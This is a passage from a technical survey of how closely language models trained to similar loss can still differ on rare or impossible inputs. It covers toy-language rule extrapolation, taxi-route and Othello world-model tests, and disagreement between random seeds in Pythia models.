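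Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that in-context learning follows predictably from next-token training. This is consistent with Proposition 3.1, because they study text like the training text, and the proposition concerns prompts that have almost no weight in the average loss on such text. They measure in-context learning by how much the loss falls as the context grows, and a small KL preserves this drop. By the chain rule, if KL(p||q) ≤ ε, the average loss of q at every position is within ε of that of p, so the whole curve of loss against position is nearly the same for both models.

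### Whether example-style prompts are rare in training text

The proof depends on c being well below 1, which means that text consisting of many examples of one task must be rare. That was a reasonable assumption about web text. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, observe that strict prompts of this kind are uncommon in training data but looser parallels are common. For instance, a medical abstract may mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013".

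To find such pairs, Chen and colleagues trained a model briefly on one phrase and checked whether its prediction of the other improved. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Accuracy on in-context tasks fell by 51% in relative terms, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The random tokens probably exaggerate the effect, because they teach a model that patterns do not repeat, whereas deleting the pairs would only have removed evidence that they do. The experiment still suggests that models can learn to use the examples in a prompt by training on common text that does not look like one. If a network generalises from these parallels, there is no reason to expect it to fail on strict prompts, even if its training data contained none.

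Many developers have since added a stage called mid-training, in which they continue training on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes question-answer pairs and instruction data as common ingredients, and mentions better adaptation to a few examples as one benefit of question-answer pairs. The mid-training pool for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contained 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the pool also contained posts from the Stack Exchange websites, rearranged as questions and answers.

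*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a more detailed record for the successor model, listing every source in a mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens. Synthetic question-answer sets make up 13.9% of the mixture and instruction data 6.1%. The last column shows the average document length for each source, calculated by dividing its tokens by its number of documents.

| Source in the Olmo 3 mixture | Share of tokens | Average tokens per document |
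|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads | 5.9% | 58 |
| Reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia passages | 3.0% | 184 |
| Synthetic question-answer pairs from the Nemotron web data | 5.0% | 472 |
| FLAN instruction data | 5.0% | 338 |
| Tülu 3 instruction data | 1.1% | 759 |

A fifth of the mixture therefore has something like the form of a task with its answer. That is much closer to a prompt than a biography is, but it does not mean that a fifth of the text is prompts with many examples. An average Reddit document of 58 tokens has room for about one question. Some documents in the other sources could be long enough, since twenty short examples might fit into a few hundred tokens, but the published shares are not enough to tell how many of them contain a series of examples of a single task.

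Similar material has also moved into the main stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model trained on 20 trillion tokens, describes a pretraining corpus that includes synthetic text in the style of fine-tuning data, covering code, science and general tasks. All of this makes the assumption of extreme rarity less safe for recent models than for GPT-3, but the evidence is indirect, and a count of prompts with many examples would be better.

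The KL would be much larger if even a modest share of training documents were such prompts. Suppose 1% of them are lists of 30 examples of one task, and that p gives each right answer a probability of 0.9. A model whose top answer is wrong whenever ten or more examples precede it would get the last 20 answers in each list wrong. Each error adds at least 0.368 nats, so the KL would average at least 0.074 nats per document, instead of a few billionths. For documents of 1,024 tokens this is 0.00007 nats per token, about a fiftieth of the variation between seeds in Sengupta's experiment, so the fault would still not be detectable from the overall test loss. But a training set of a billion documents would contain ten million of these lists, with 200 million answers that contradict the faulty behaviour.

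## Completing ungrammatical prompts in a toy language

In the toy language of a's followed by equally many b's, the prompt abaa never occurs, whereas a prompt made of thirty examples is only rare in training text. Two models can complete abaa differently without increasing the KL divergence between them, so its completion is a case of functional non-identifiability.

Reizinger and colleagues describe the language as the set of strings that satisfy two rules. The balance rule requires equal numbers of a's and b's, and the order rule forbids an a after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the order rule, but a model can still satisfy the balance rule by adding bb. They use the term "rule extrapolation" for following the unbroken rule when the other has been broken.

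### Three ways of training a small Transformer

Reizinger and colleagues trained a five-layer Transformer on every sentence of up to 256 letters. They then had it complete every eight-letter string of a's and b's that cannot begin a sentence. Its completions obeyed the balance rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds.

They also trained two versions of the network on ungrammatical prompts with completions. The completions always left one letter too many in the adversarial version and always balanced the counts in the oracle version. This extra training scored only the completions, so it did not teach the networks to produce the prompts.

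| Training | Validation loss, mean ± standard deviation | Prompts completed with equal counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 ± 0.0011 | 43.7% ± 4.7 | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 ± 0.00094 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 ± 0.00025 | 83% ± 12.2 | 63.4% to 100% |

Reizinger and colleagues conclude that all three versions reach the same minimal test loss, and therefore that the loss is insensitive to rule extrapolation. They are right about the insensitivity, but the experiment supports it less directly than it appears to from the table.

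#### The losses are close but not equal

We calculated the lowest possible loss and the prompt counts below ourselves. There are 128 sentences of up to 256 letters. If they are equally frequent, their entropy is ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats per sentence. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by five of the same six researchers, built on the same training code and averaged the loss over all positions, including the padding after short sentences. That makes 257 predictions per sentence, so the lowest possible loss is 4.85/257 ≈ 0.0189.

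If the first experiment used the same convention, the ordinary networks were about 0.67 nats per sentence above the floor, the adversarial ones 0.88 and the oracle ones 0.26. These gaps are not negligible. The oracle networks also have a clearly lower loss than the ordinary ones, and the networks rank in the same order by loss as by balance, so a better fit to the language might improve rule extrapolation.

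The chain rule removes part of this worry. By that rule, ungrammatical prompts have zero weight in the loss, so the networks' completions of them cannot have caused any of the excess loss. The follow-up removes most of the rest, because three other types of network came closer to the floor and balanced the counts less often than its Transformer did.

#### The other two versions saw more data

The adversarial and oracle networks differ from the ordinary one because their training included examples of what to do after an ungrammatical prompt, so the comparison does not measure how much the results of ordinary training could vary. It does show that a network of this size can learn either behaviour with a similar loss on grammatical text. The mathematics alone does not guarantee this, because a small network might have been unable to learn a different behaviour for ungrammatical prompts without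 doing worse on grammatical ones.

The variation between ordinary seeds is better evidence about ordinary training. All 20 runs used the same sentences, and their accuracies ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%, so they must have completed some of the same prompts differently.

#### An untrained network is a weak baseline

Reizinger and colleagues put chance performance at zero because the untrained network scored zero. Mészáros and colleagues use a better baseline, a model that chooses a, b or the end of the string with equal probability at every step. This model balances the counts of a and b for 15.4% of the prompts.

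An even simpler strategy does better. Of the 256 strings of eight letters, five can begin a sentence, which leaves 251 test prompts:

| Test prompts | Number | What balance requires |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 69 | stopping at once |
| More a's than b's | 89 | adding b's |
| More b's than a's | 93 | adding a's |

A model that always stops immediately gets 69 of the 251 prompts right, or 27.5%. The ordinary networks average 43.7%, which is 16 points higher, and even the worst seed beat this baseline. The networks therefore do extrapolate the balance rule to some extent, though their raw score overstates how much.

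The best ordinary network may have learned to add b's while the a's outnumber them and to stop otherwise. This procedure fits the training sentences, where only b's and the end of the string ever follow a b. It completes the prompts in the first two rows of the table correctly but fails on those in the third. That gives 158 of 251 prompts right, or 62.9%, which is exactly the highest accuracy of any ordinary seed. The match may be a coincidence, and only the individual completions could confirm that the network learned this procedure. If it did, it agreed with the balance rule on some ungrammatical prompts without having learned the rule itself.

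### From probability zero to one in a million

In effect, the adversarial and oracle networks trained on a mixture of sentences and ungrammatical strings. Suppose instead that the share of ungrammatical material is tiny. With probability 1 − λ, each string in the data is a sentence of the language, and with probability λ = 10⁻⁶ it is random, produced by choosing a, b or the end with equal probability at every step:

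p = (1 − λ) · (sentences) + λ · (random strings)

Every prompt now has positive probability. The probability of abaa, for example, is 10⁻⁶/81, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The distribution p therefore determines the next-token distribution after every prompt, so the model is identifiable in the strict sense.

However, the completion that p defines for abaa has little to do with the balance rule. Only a random string can begin with abaa, so under p the next token is a, b or the end with equal probability, and the finished string is balanced only about 6.5% of the time. Strict identifiability fixes p's completion, but the noise determines what that completion is. If the noise consisted of balanced strings with their letters in random order, p would obey the balance rule after abaa.

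Now let q equal p after every prefix that can begin a sentence. After every other prefix, q gives 0.98 to the token that restores balance (or to the end, if the counts already match) and 0.01 to each of the other two. The local KL is then

(1/3) · [ ln(0.333/0.98) + 2 · ln(0.333/0.01) ] ≈ 1.98 nats

A string can become ungrammatical only if it is random, which happens once in a million strings. From that point on, a random string has three more predictions on average, including the one that ends it. By the chain rule,

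KL(p||q) ≤ 10⁻⁶ × 3 × 1.98 ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats

This is the KL divergence from changing the completions of all the infinitely many ungrammatical prompts at once. Since q completes abaa with bb and then stops about 94% of the time, the property "usually leaves abaa unbalanced" holds for p and fails for q. The property is therefore ε-non-identifiable for any ε of at least 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. By comparison, the standard deviation of the loss between the ordinary seeds was 0.0011 per position, or about 0.28 nats per sentence, nearly fifty thousand times that threshold.

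The change from λ = 0 to λ = 10⁻⁶ would hardly ever affect training either. If someone drew 128 strings from p, as many as in the original training set, the probability of drawing even one random string would be 0.00013. Otherwise the training set would contain only ordinary sentences. The difference would matter only with far more data. At λ = 10⁻⁶, a billion strings would include about a thousand random ones, while at λ = 0 a sample of any size would include none.

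### Inductive bias as the explanation

Reizinger and colleagues attribute rule extrapolation to inductive bias. They argue that something in training other than the loss must favour balanced completions of ungrammatical prompts, because the loss does not reward these completions, yet trained networks produce them more often than chance. They compare inductive bias to a prior distribution over models, because training reaches some minimal-loss models more often than others. They also point out that non-identifiability can be useful, because a suitable bias can supply what is missing when the loss does not capture everything people want from a model.

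Inductive bias is the main reply to the worry that non-identifiability makes trained models unpredictable, and this reply is correct but incomplete. The network uses the same weights for grammatical and ungrammatical prompts, so training on grammatical prompts must affect how it completes ungrammatical ones in some way. But appealing to inductive bias doesn't yet explain why the figure is 43.7% rather than 5% or 95%, or which of two rules a network will keep when it cannot keep both.

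The bias also does not make the completions identifiable in this experiment, even among the solutions that the optimiser can reach. The 20 ordinary seeds all used the same procedure and still produced different completions.

### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues repeated the experiment with six languages, each made of two rules, and five types of network. The networks were a Transformer, an LSTM, its newer extension xLSTM, Mamba (which replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism with a running state) and a linear model, which failed to learn any of the languages. Every test prompt broke one rule in a way no completion could fix. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each network's completion followed the other rule, averaged over five seeds.

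| Language | Rule that can still hold | Uniform guessing | LSTM | Mamba | xLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then a string with an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 59.1 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50.0 | 100 | 95.9 | 100 | 6.7 |
| a's, then equally many b's | equal counts | 15.4 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 43.8 | 65.7 |
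| Nested brackets and parentheses | brackets nested and paired | 12.7 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 68.9 | 98.0 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal runs | equal counts | 0.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 18.7 |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nesting optional | brackets paired | 12.7 | 100 | 68.4 | 76.7 | 98.0 |

No architecture does best on every language. The Transformer does best on three of the four languages that involve matching counts or brackets, and is close behind the LSTM on the fourth. It does worst on the two that require telling even numbers from odd. It also does poorly on these two languages when the prompts are grammatical, following the even-number rule after only 39.3% of them in one language and 15.8% in the other. Mészáros and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that Transformers struggle to compute parity.

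The results for the original a-b language provide the comparison that the first experiment lacked. The LSTM, Mamba and xLSTM all reached a test loss of 0.019, equal to the floor at the precision reported, without any extra training data. Their average accuracies ranged from 29.6% for Mamba, barely above the 27.5% that a model gets by always stopping, to 43.8%. The standard deviation between seeds was 21 points for the LSTM and 25 for the xLSTM, so even networks of the same type with practically the same loss behaved very differently.

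Mészáros and colleagues report the lowest test loss and the highest rule accuracies, which may come from different moments in a run. This probably inflates the accuracies and may help explain why their Transformer scored 65.7% on a test where the earlier one scored 43.7%, although theirs also had seven layers instead of five. The ranking also depends on the decoding method. The Transformer did best outside the two parity languages with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but the LSTM did best when the researchers sampled tokens from the networks' distributions.

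People do not agree on the right completion either. In a pilot study, Mészáros and colleagues showed 14 participants three sentences such as aabb and asked them to complete prompts such as abaa. Only 41.5% of the valid answers balanced the counts. The researchers stress that the sample is too small for a comparison with the networks, but the result suggests that balancing the counts is only one reasonable way to continue.

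### Simplicity and the choice of rule

To say what a model ought to do with an impossible prompt, Mészáros and colleagues adapt Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simple ones. In their version, an explanation i is a program that gives a next-token distribution after every prefix, including prefixes that never occur. Its weight after training on data D is proportional to

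2^(−K_i) · p_i(D)

Here K_i, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and p_i(D) is the probability it assigns to the training data. The method completes a prompt by averaging the programs' predictions with these weights.

For ordinary prompts, the second factor eventually dominates, because the data rule out bad explanations. But two programs that differ only after ungrammatical prompts give the training data the same probability, so their relative weight is always the one set by the prior, which is the theory's precise form of inductive bias. If one program is ten bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the other, whether there are a hundred training sentences or a trillion.

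It is much harder to say which completion the prior favours. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and differences of a few bits depend on the programming language. For example, two short programs can both generate the a-b language perfectly but complete abaa differently. One adds b's while there are more a's than b's and then stops, so it completes abaa with bb. The other counts the a's before the first b and writes that many b's in total, so it stops immediately after abaa, which has one a before the first b and already contains one b. It isn't obvious which program is simpler.

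Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probability that a Transformer gave to every eight-letter string during training. The model first moved probability towards strings that obey the order rule, whether balanced or not, and only later concentrated it on the actual sentences. They argue that the order rule is simpler, so a learner that prefers simplicity should acquire it first. An LSTM followed a similar path, while Mamba favoured ordered strings even before training. Each observation comes from a single seed. The observations also fit a more modest explanation, that a network can check order by remembering whether a b has occurred but must count to check balance.

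By the researchers' measure, all the networks also followed the order rule, a's before b's, in every completion of an ungrammatical prompt, though they balanced the counts much less often. But this measure checks only the added letters, so a network that adds nothing passes automatically, which is how the linear model scored 100%.

### Later tests with two competing rules

Several later experiments train networks on data that fit two rules equally well and then test them on inputs where the rules give different answers. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does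 move?", and only moving the main one gives correct English.

All the networks were perfect on the ambiguous sentences. Their behaviour on the other sentences depended on a second task in the training data, copying statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause between subject and verb, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them had such a clause, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule. With certain mixtures, the stable runs split into two groups, with accuracies near 0% and near 100%, while other runs kept switching during training even though their accuracy on ambiguous sentences stayed constant. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies the same kind of two-peaked split with 80 seeds per setting. So the architecture and optimiser alone do not determine which rule a network learns. Training data with no direct bearing on the disputed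 case can determine it, and the random seed may do so when the data do not.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a task closer to the a-b language. They trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses on which checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses always gave the same answer as checking for proper nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. On strings with equal numbers but improper nesting, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small third group used only the first symbol. These networks output yes or no instead of predicting tokens, so the result applies to language models only by analogy.

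Li and colleagues' results complicate the idea that networks prefer the simplest rule, because which rule is simplest would have to depend on the network. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more readily than three-layer networks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that people often think favours simple solutions, made nesting more common in two-layer networks and counting more common in the others. Li and colleagues could still often use a network's attention patterns on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow, so a difference that does not show up in the loss may still be visible inside the network.

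In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) study prefixes that are rare instead of impossible. They trained small Transformers on artificial grammars in which phrases can contain phrases of the same kind, to any depth. The networks handled a phrase equally well after short and long prefixes, but less well after deeply nested ones, which the grammars seldom produce. The data distribution defines the right continuation for these nested prefixes, but the networks' errors on them added little to their average loss.

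## Predicting taxi routes and game moves after a detour

A model's faults are even easier to miss when researchers check only whether its next token is allowed. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a counting game based on Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks. Nobody wins, and the game ends when the board is full. Players can drop a disk into any column that still has room, so to choose a valid move they only need to know how many disks each column holds.

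A model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 can make an invalid move only if some column is full. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions. The model therefore makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions without having learned anything about the state of the game.

### Long distinguishing sequences

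The counting game is a deterministic finite automaton: it has finitely many states, and each valid token leads from one state to exactly one other. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two distinct states of the smallest automaton for a language, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. But that continuation may be very long. An empty board and a board with one disk in column 1 allow the same seven moves. The shortest continuation that separates them is 1,000 disks in column 1, because the last one fits only if the board started empty. A test that checks only single tokens will therefore rarely detect that a model confuses the two boards.

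Vafa and colleagues prove that a model generates exactly the valid sequences if and only if it allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence. Like the guarantee of a unique minimum, this holds only in the exact case, so a model that is right about nearly every next token may still be wrong about most of the states.

They propose two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, samples 30 continuations after one of them, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 0.01. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and considers the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the sequence where they are valid and rejects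 after the other. The model that ignores the board has a recall of zero.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then applied these tests to Transformers that they had trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of turns, where a turn is one of eight compass directions. They built the routes in three ways:

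- **Shortest paths** connect the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014.
- **Noisy shortest paths** connect the same points on 50 versions of the map, each with random traffic delays.
- **Random walks** begin at a random intersection and take a random street at each step, for up to 100 steps. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

| Training routes | Number of sequences | Top next turn is valid | Compression | Distinction recall |
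|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for valid turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. When the models planned whole routes between pairs of points that were not in their training data, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible.

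To test the models off their usual routes, Vafa and colleagues forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random valid one, while keeping the destination reachable within the length limit. The table shows the share of routes that the models completed validly.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
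| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In a harder version, each forced turn was the valid turn the model ranked lowest. The random-walk model then completed 93% of routes when half the turns were forced and 51% when three quarters were.

At a detour rate of 1%, the shortest-path model completed 69% of routes. Its training routes average about 38 turns, and about 68% of routes of that length would contain no detour at all (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). Our rough calculation therefore suggests that a single detour was nearly always enough to make the model fail.

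### Othello

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in two existing models of the board game Othello. One had learned from championship games and the other from synthetic games. The two had performed similarly on earlier tests, including the test of valid next moves. With random detours, they completed these shares of games without an illegal move:

| Training games | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 25% | 50% |
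|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The compression scores were 0.00 for the championship model and 0.98 for the synthetic one. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, more than half of the games would contain no detour. Most of the championship model's 0.66 therefore probably comes from games without detours.

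### What the wider data changed

Vafa and colleagues conclude that models trained on random or synthetic sequences recover more of the underlying structure. In the taxi experiment, the support of the training distribution may explain why. The shortest-path data contain one route for each start and destination, so a prefix that leaves this route has probability zero, like abaa in the toy language. The noisy data contain at most 50 routes per pair, and most detours leave those routes too. After such a detour, a model's predictions depend on its inductive bias. The models were trained on millions of other routes through Manhattan's streets, but they did not generalize from those routes to recover from a wrong turn.

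Random walks, by contrast, can follow any valid route within the length limit. A prefix with several detours is therefore rare but possible, and the data distribution assigns zero probability to any turn where there is no street. So only the random-walk model's failures occur on inputs that are rare in the strict sense. The failures of the other two models are cases of functional non-identifiability.

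The random-walk model also had far more data than the shortest-path model, and 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million. But the noisy-path model was as large as the random-walk model, and *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that it trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion counting repeated passes, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. It still failed after detours, so the kind of route seems to matter more than the amount of training.

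### Where the random-walk model goes wrong

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets, and they concluded that the model had no coherent map. Beckmann and colleagues dispute this. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the same model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was correct at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's apparent position next to its goal. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the turn that would have reached the goal from the new position.

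According to the researchers, the model represents the street map well but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it. This happens mainly in situations rare in training, when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. States with at least 40 turns taken and at least 20 still to go make up 0.4% of ordinary held-out data but 32.3% of the harder detour test. In such states, the internal signal for the current position weakens, and signals for other intersections can interfere with it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the share of completed routes rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Errors in tracking position therefore explain some of the model's failures, though more than a quarter of routes still failed.

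Readings of this kind are weaker evidence than edits. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary chose White's moves to maximize the errors of a probe, a classifier that reads the board position from a model's activations. The probe made many more errors, but the adversary was still ineffective at getting the model to make illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues' evidence is stronger because changing the position signal also changed the model's turns.

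Their defence does not apply to the other two taxi models. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard for the shortest-path model, and 17.1% for the noisy-path model. In the harder detour test, these models completed 0.0% and 0.2% of routes, respectively.

### Other training objectives on the same routes

Different training methods can also produce models that predict ordinary next turns equally well but differ after detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained four Transformers on the random walks. One used ordinary next-token prediction. Two others also learned to predict several tokens ahead, one with multi-token prediction and the other with a variant called joint multi-token prediction. The fourth used the researchers' own method, NextLat. During training, NextLat adds a small network that predicts the Transformer's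 next hidden state from the next token and the current hidden state (the vector from which the Transformer computes its next-token probabilities). The aim is to make the hidden state a compact summary of the past information needed to predict the future.

| Training objective | Top next turn is valid | Valid routes, no detours | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
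| Next token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Joint multi-token | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

All four models score perfectly on next turns, but after detours the next-token model fails on three times as many routes as either of the best two. NextLat only ties with multi-token prediction on detours, although Teoh and colleagues write that it beats every alternative on all their measures. The compression score predicts performance after detours poorly here, since the joint model has by far the lowest score but still does slightly better than the next-token model.

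The 85% is not necessarily an improvement on the 74% that Vafa and colleagues found, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, used a different network shape, and tested only pairs of points at most 50 turns apart.

Beckmann and colleagues later compared networks of the same shape on detours that forced the turns the model ranked lowest. The next-token network completed 77.5% of routes and the NextLat network 78.5%. NextLat's ten-point advantage under random detours shrank to one point in this harder test, which suggests that the advantage depends on the kind of detour.

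Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, went back to the shortest-path data. They compared next-token training with multi-token prediction over four and eight tokens, and with versions that also pull each look-ahead prediction towards the hidden state the network actually reaches later. Without detours, all five models produced valid routes at least 99.3% of the time. With detours at 1% of turns, they completed these shares, each with a standard error of about 0.015:

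| Training objective | Valid routes, 1% detours |
|---|---|
| Next token | 0.692 |
| Four tokens | 0.708 |
| Eight tokens | 0.716 |
| Four tokens, with hidden-state targets | 0.727 |
| Eight tokens, with hidden-state targets | 0.733 |

The gap between the first and last rows is about twice its standard error. If about 31% of routes contain a detour, as the first row suggests, the next-token model recovered from almost none of them and the best model from perhaps one in seven. This improvement, if it holds up, is far smaller than the gain from training on random walks.

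Training a model to predict several tokens ahead helps after detours, but it can also make the model slightly worse at choosing its next step. In smaller experiments on artificial street networks, Zhong and colleagues tested positions where an illegal shortcut leads towards the same future as a legal move. The total probability of legal moves was 0.998 with next-token training and 0.989 with four-token prediction. The hidden-state targets raised it to 0.994.

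### Valid moves are not a measure of KL

These experiments show that models with a nearly perfect average score can fail on unusual inputs, but the score counts valid moves and does not measure KL divergence. A model can give a valid move the wrong probability, and even if its top choice is always valid, it may give some probability to invalid moves. The results therefore do not show that any of the models is within a small ε of its data.

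The two measures can differ widely in the counting game. Suppose the players choose at random among the columns that still have room. The first column typically fills after about 6,700 of the 7,000 moves, and from then on the model that ignores the board assigns probability to full columns. With j columns full, the local KL is ln(7/(7 − j)). By our calculation, this adds up to about 160 nats over a game, or 0.023 nats per move. That is six times the variation between seeds in Sengupta's experiment, so an ordinary comparison of losses would easily reveal this model's error.

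The published results imply that the shortest-path taxi model has a KL of at least about 0.021 nats per route, but they give no upper limit. The data contain one route for each pair of points, so the turns have zero entropy once the start and destination are known. In 3% of cases, the model's route was not the shortest. Where it left the correct route, the model must have given the correct turn a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Averaged over all routes, this is at least 0.03 × 0.693 ≈ 0.021 nats.

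A small KL is plausible but unproven for the random-walk model. Suppose the model matched the data everywhere except in the 0.4% of states that are both late in the route and far from the goal, where it gave 1% of its probability to illegal turns. This would add 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004 nats per turn, one ninetieth of the variation between Sengupta's seeds. Yet a route with 30 such turns would have a 26% chance of including an illegal one. The threshold ε/π puts a tester at a disadvantage here, as it does for rare prompts, because forced detours make these states about eighty times as common as in the data.

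Teoh and colleagues' four models may also have different losses even though their scores for next turns are equal. When they trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters on web text, the NextLat model with the same one-step horizon had a loss about 0.03 nats per token higher than the ordinary model. For the random walks, researchers could measure the KL directly, because they can calculate the entropy from the map.

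## Language models trained separately to similar loss

The taxi models that failed after detours differed in their training routes or objectives, but models trained on the same data with the same method can also differ, because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order. In the toy language, this randomness alone made the 20 ordinary seeds complete some impossible prompts differently. Researchers have also compared separately trained models of natural text to find out how much they disagree, on what kind of text, and whether models with similar losses do equally well on other tasks.

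### Agreement between seeds during training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared copies of Pythia, a family of open models built for research on training. They took five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and five copies of each size that differed only in their random seed. All the copies read the same passages from the Pile, the text collection behind Pythia. At each of 4,662 token positions, the researchers computed the local KL between the next-token distributions of two copies. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout training and found four phases:

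| Training steps | What the copies predict | Average KL between copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that depend on the context | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | The same, with increasing use of distant context | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

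The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the copies moved closer to the data and further from each other. This can happen even with two models of a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and both models start at 0.5. Each model is then 0.193 nats from the data, and the KL between them is zero. Training moves one model to 0.7 and the other to 0.9. Their distances from the data fall to 0.026 and 0.044 nats, but the KL from the first model to the second rises to 0.154 nats.

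Separately trained copies of the smallest Pythia models disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues sorted the positions by the token that came next and found that, by the end of training, the copies agreed well on frequent tokens but less on infrequent ones than they had before training. The copies also agreed more on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

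Untrained copies agree because they have learned nothing and give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so the comparison with the start of training is less dramatic than it seems. The gap between frequent and infrequent tokens at the end of training is better evidence that the seed matters more where data are scarce.

### Rare tokens and rare inputs

The frequencies in this experiment are those of the next token, while ε-non-identifiability concerns the frequency of the input, which is the prefix. A rare surname may follow a common prefix such as "the winner was", and a common token such as a comma may follow a very unusual prefix.

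Infrequent next tokens also tend to appear where many continuations are plausible, so some of the disagreement on them may reflect the number of plausible continuations rather than the tokens' rarity. Consistent with this, Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the copies agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy for the trained model to predict, and less on the others.

The copies are also too far apart to count as near-equivalent. Fehlauer and colleagues list example tokens with a KL of about 0.41 in the middle of the range and 2.87 at the top. They do not state the model size or the base of the logarithm for these figures. If the figures are in nats, the middle value is slightly more than the KL of 0.368 between a model that gives a token a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.5. Differences of this size at ordinary positions add up quickly over a document.

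### How disagreement changes with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in larger models and related it to loss. They combined several models into a pool by averaging their log-probabilities for each token and rescaling the result to sum to one. The pool always has a loss at least as low as the average of its members. The difference, which they call the spread, equals the average KL from the pool to a member, so

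average excess loss of the members = spread + excess loss of the pool

The spread is the part of the error that differs between members, so pooling removes it and leaves the error they share. In the coin example, the pool of the two models gives heads a probability of 0.82 and is 0.001 nats from the data. The members are on average 0.035 nats from the data, so nearly all of their error is spread.

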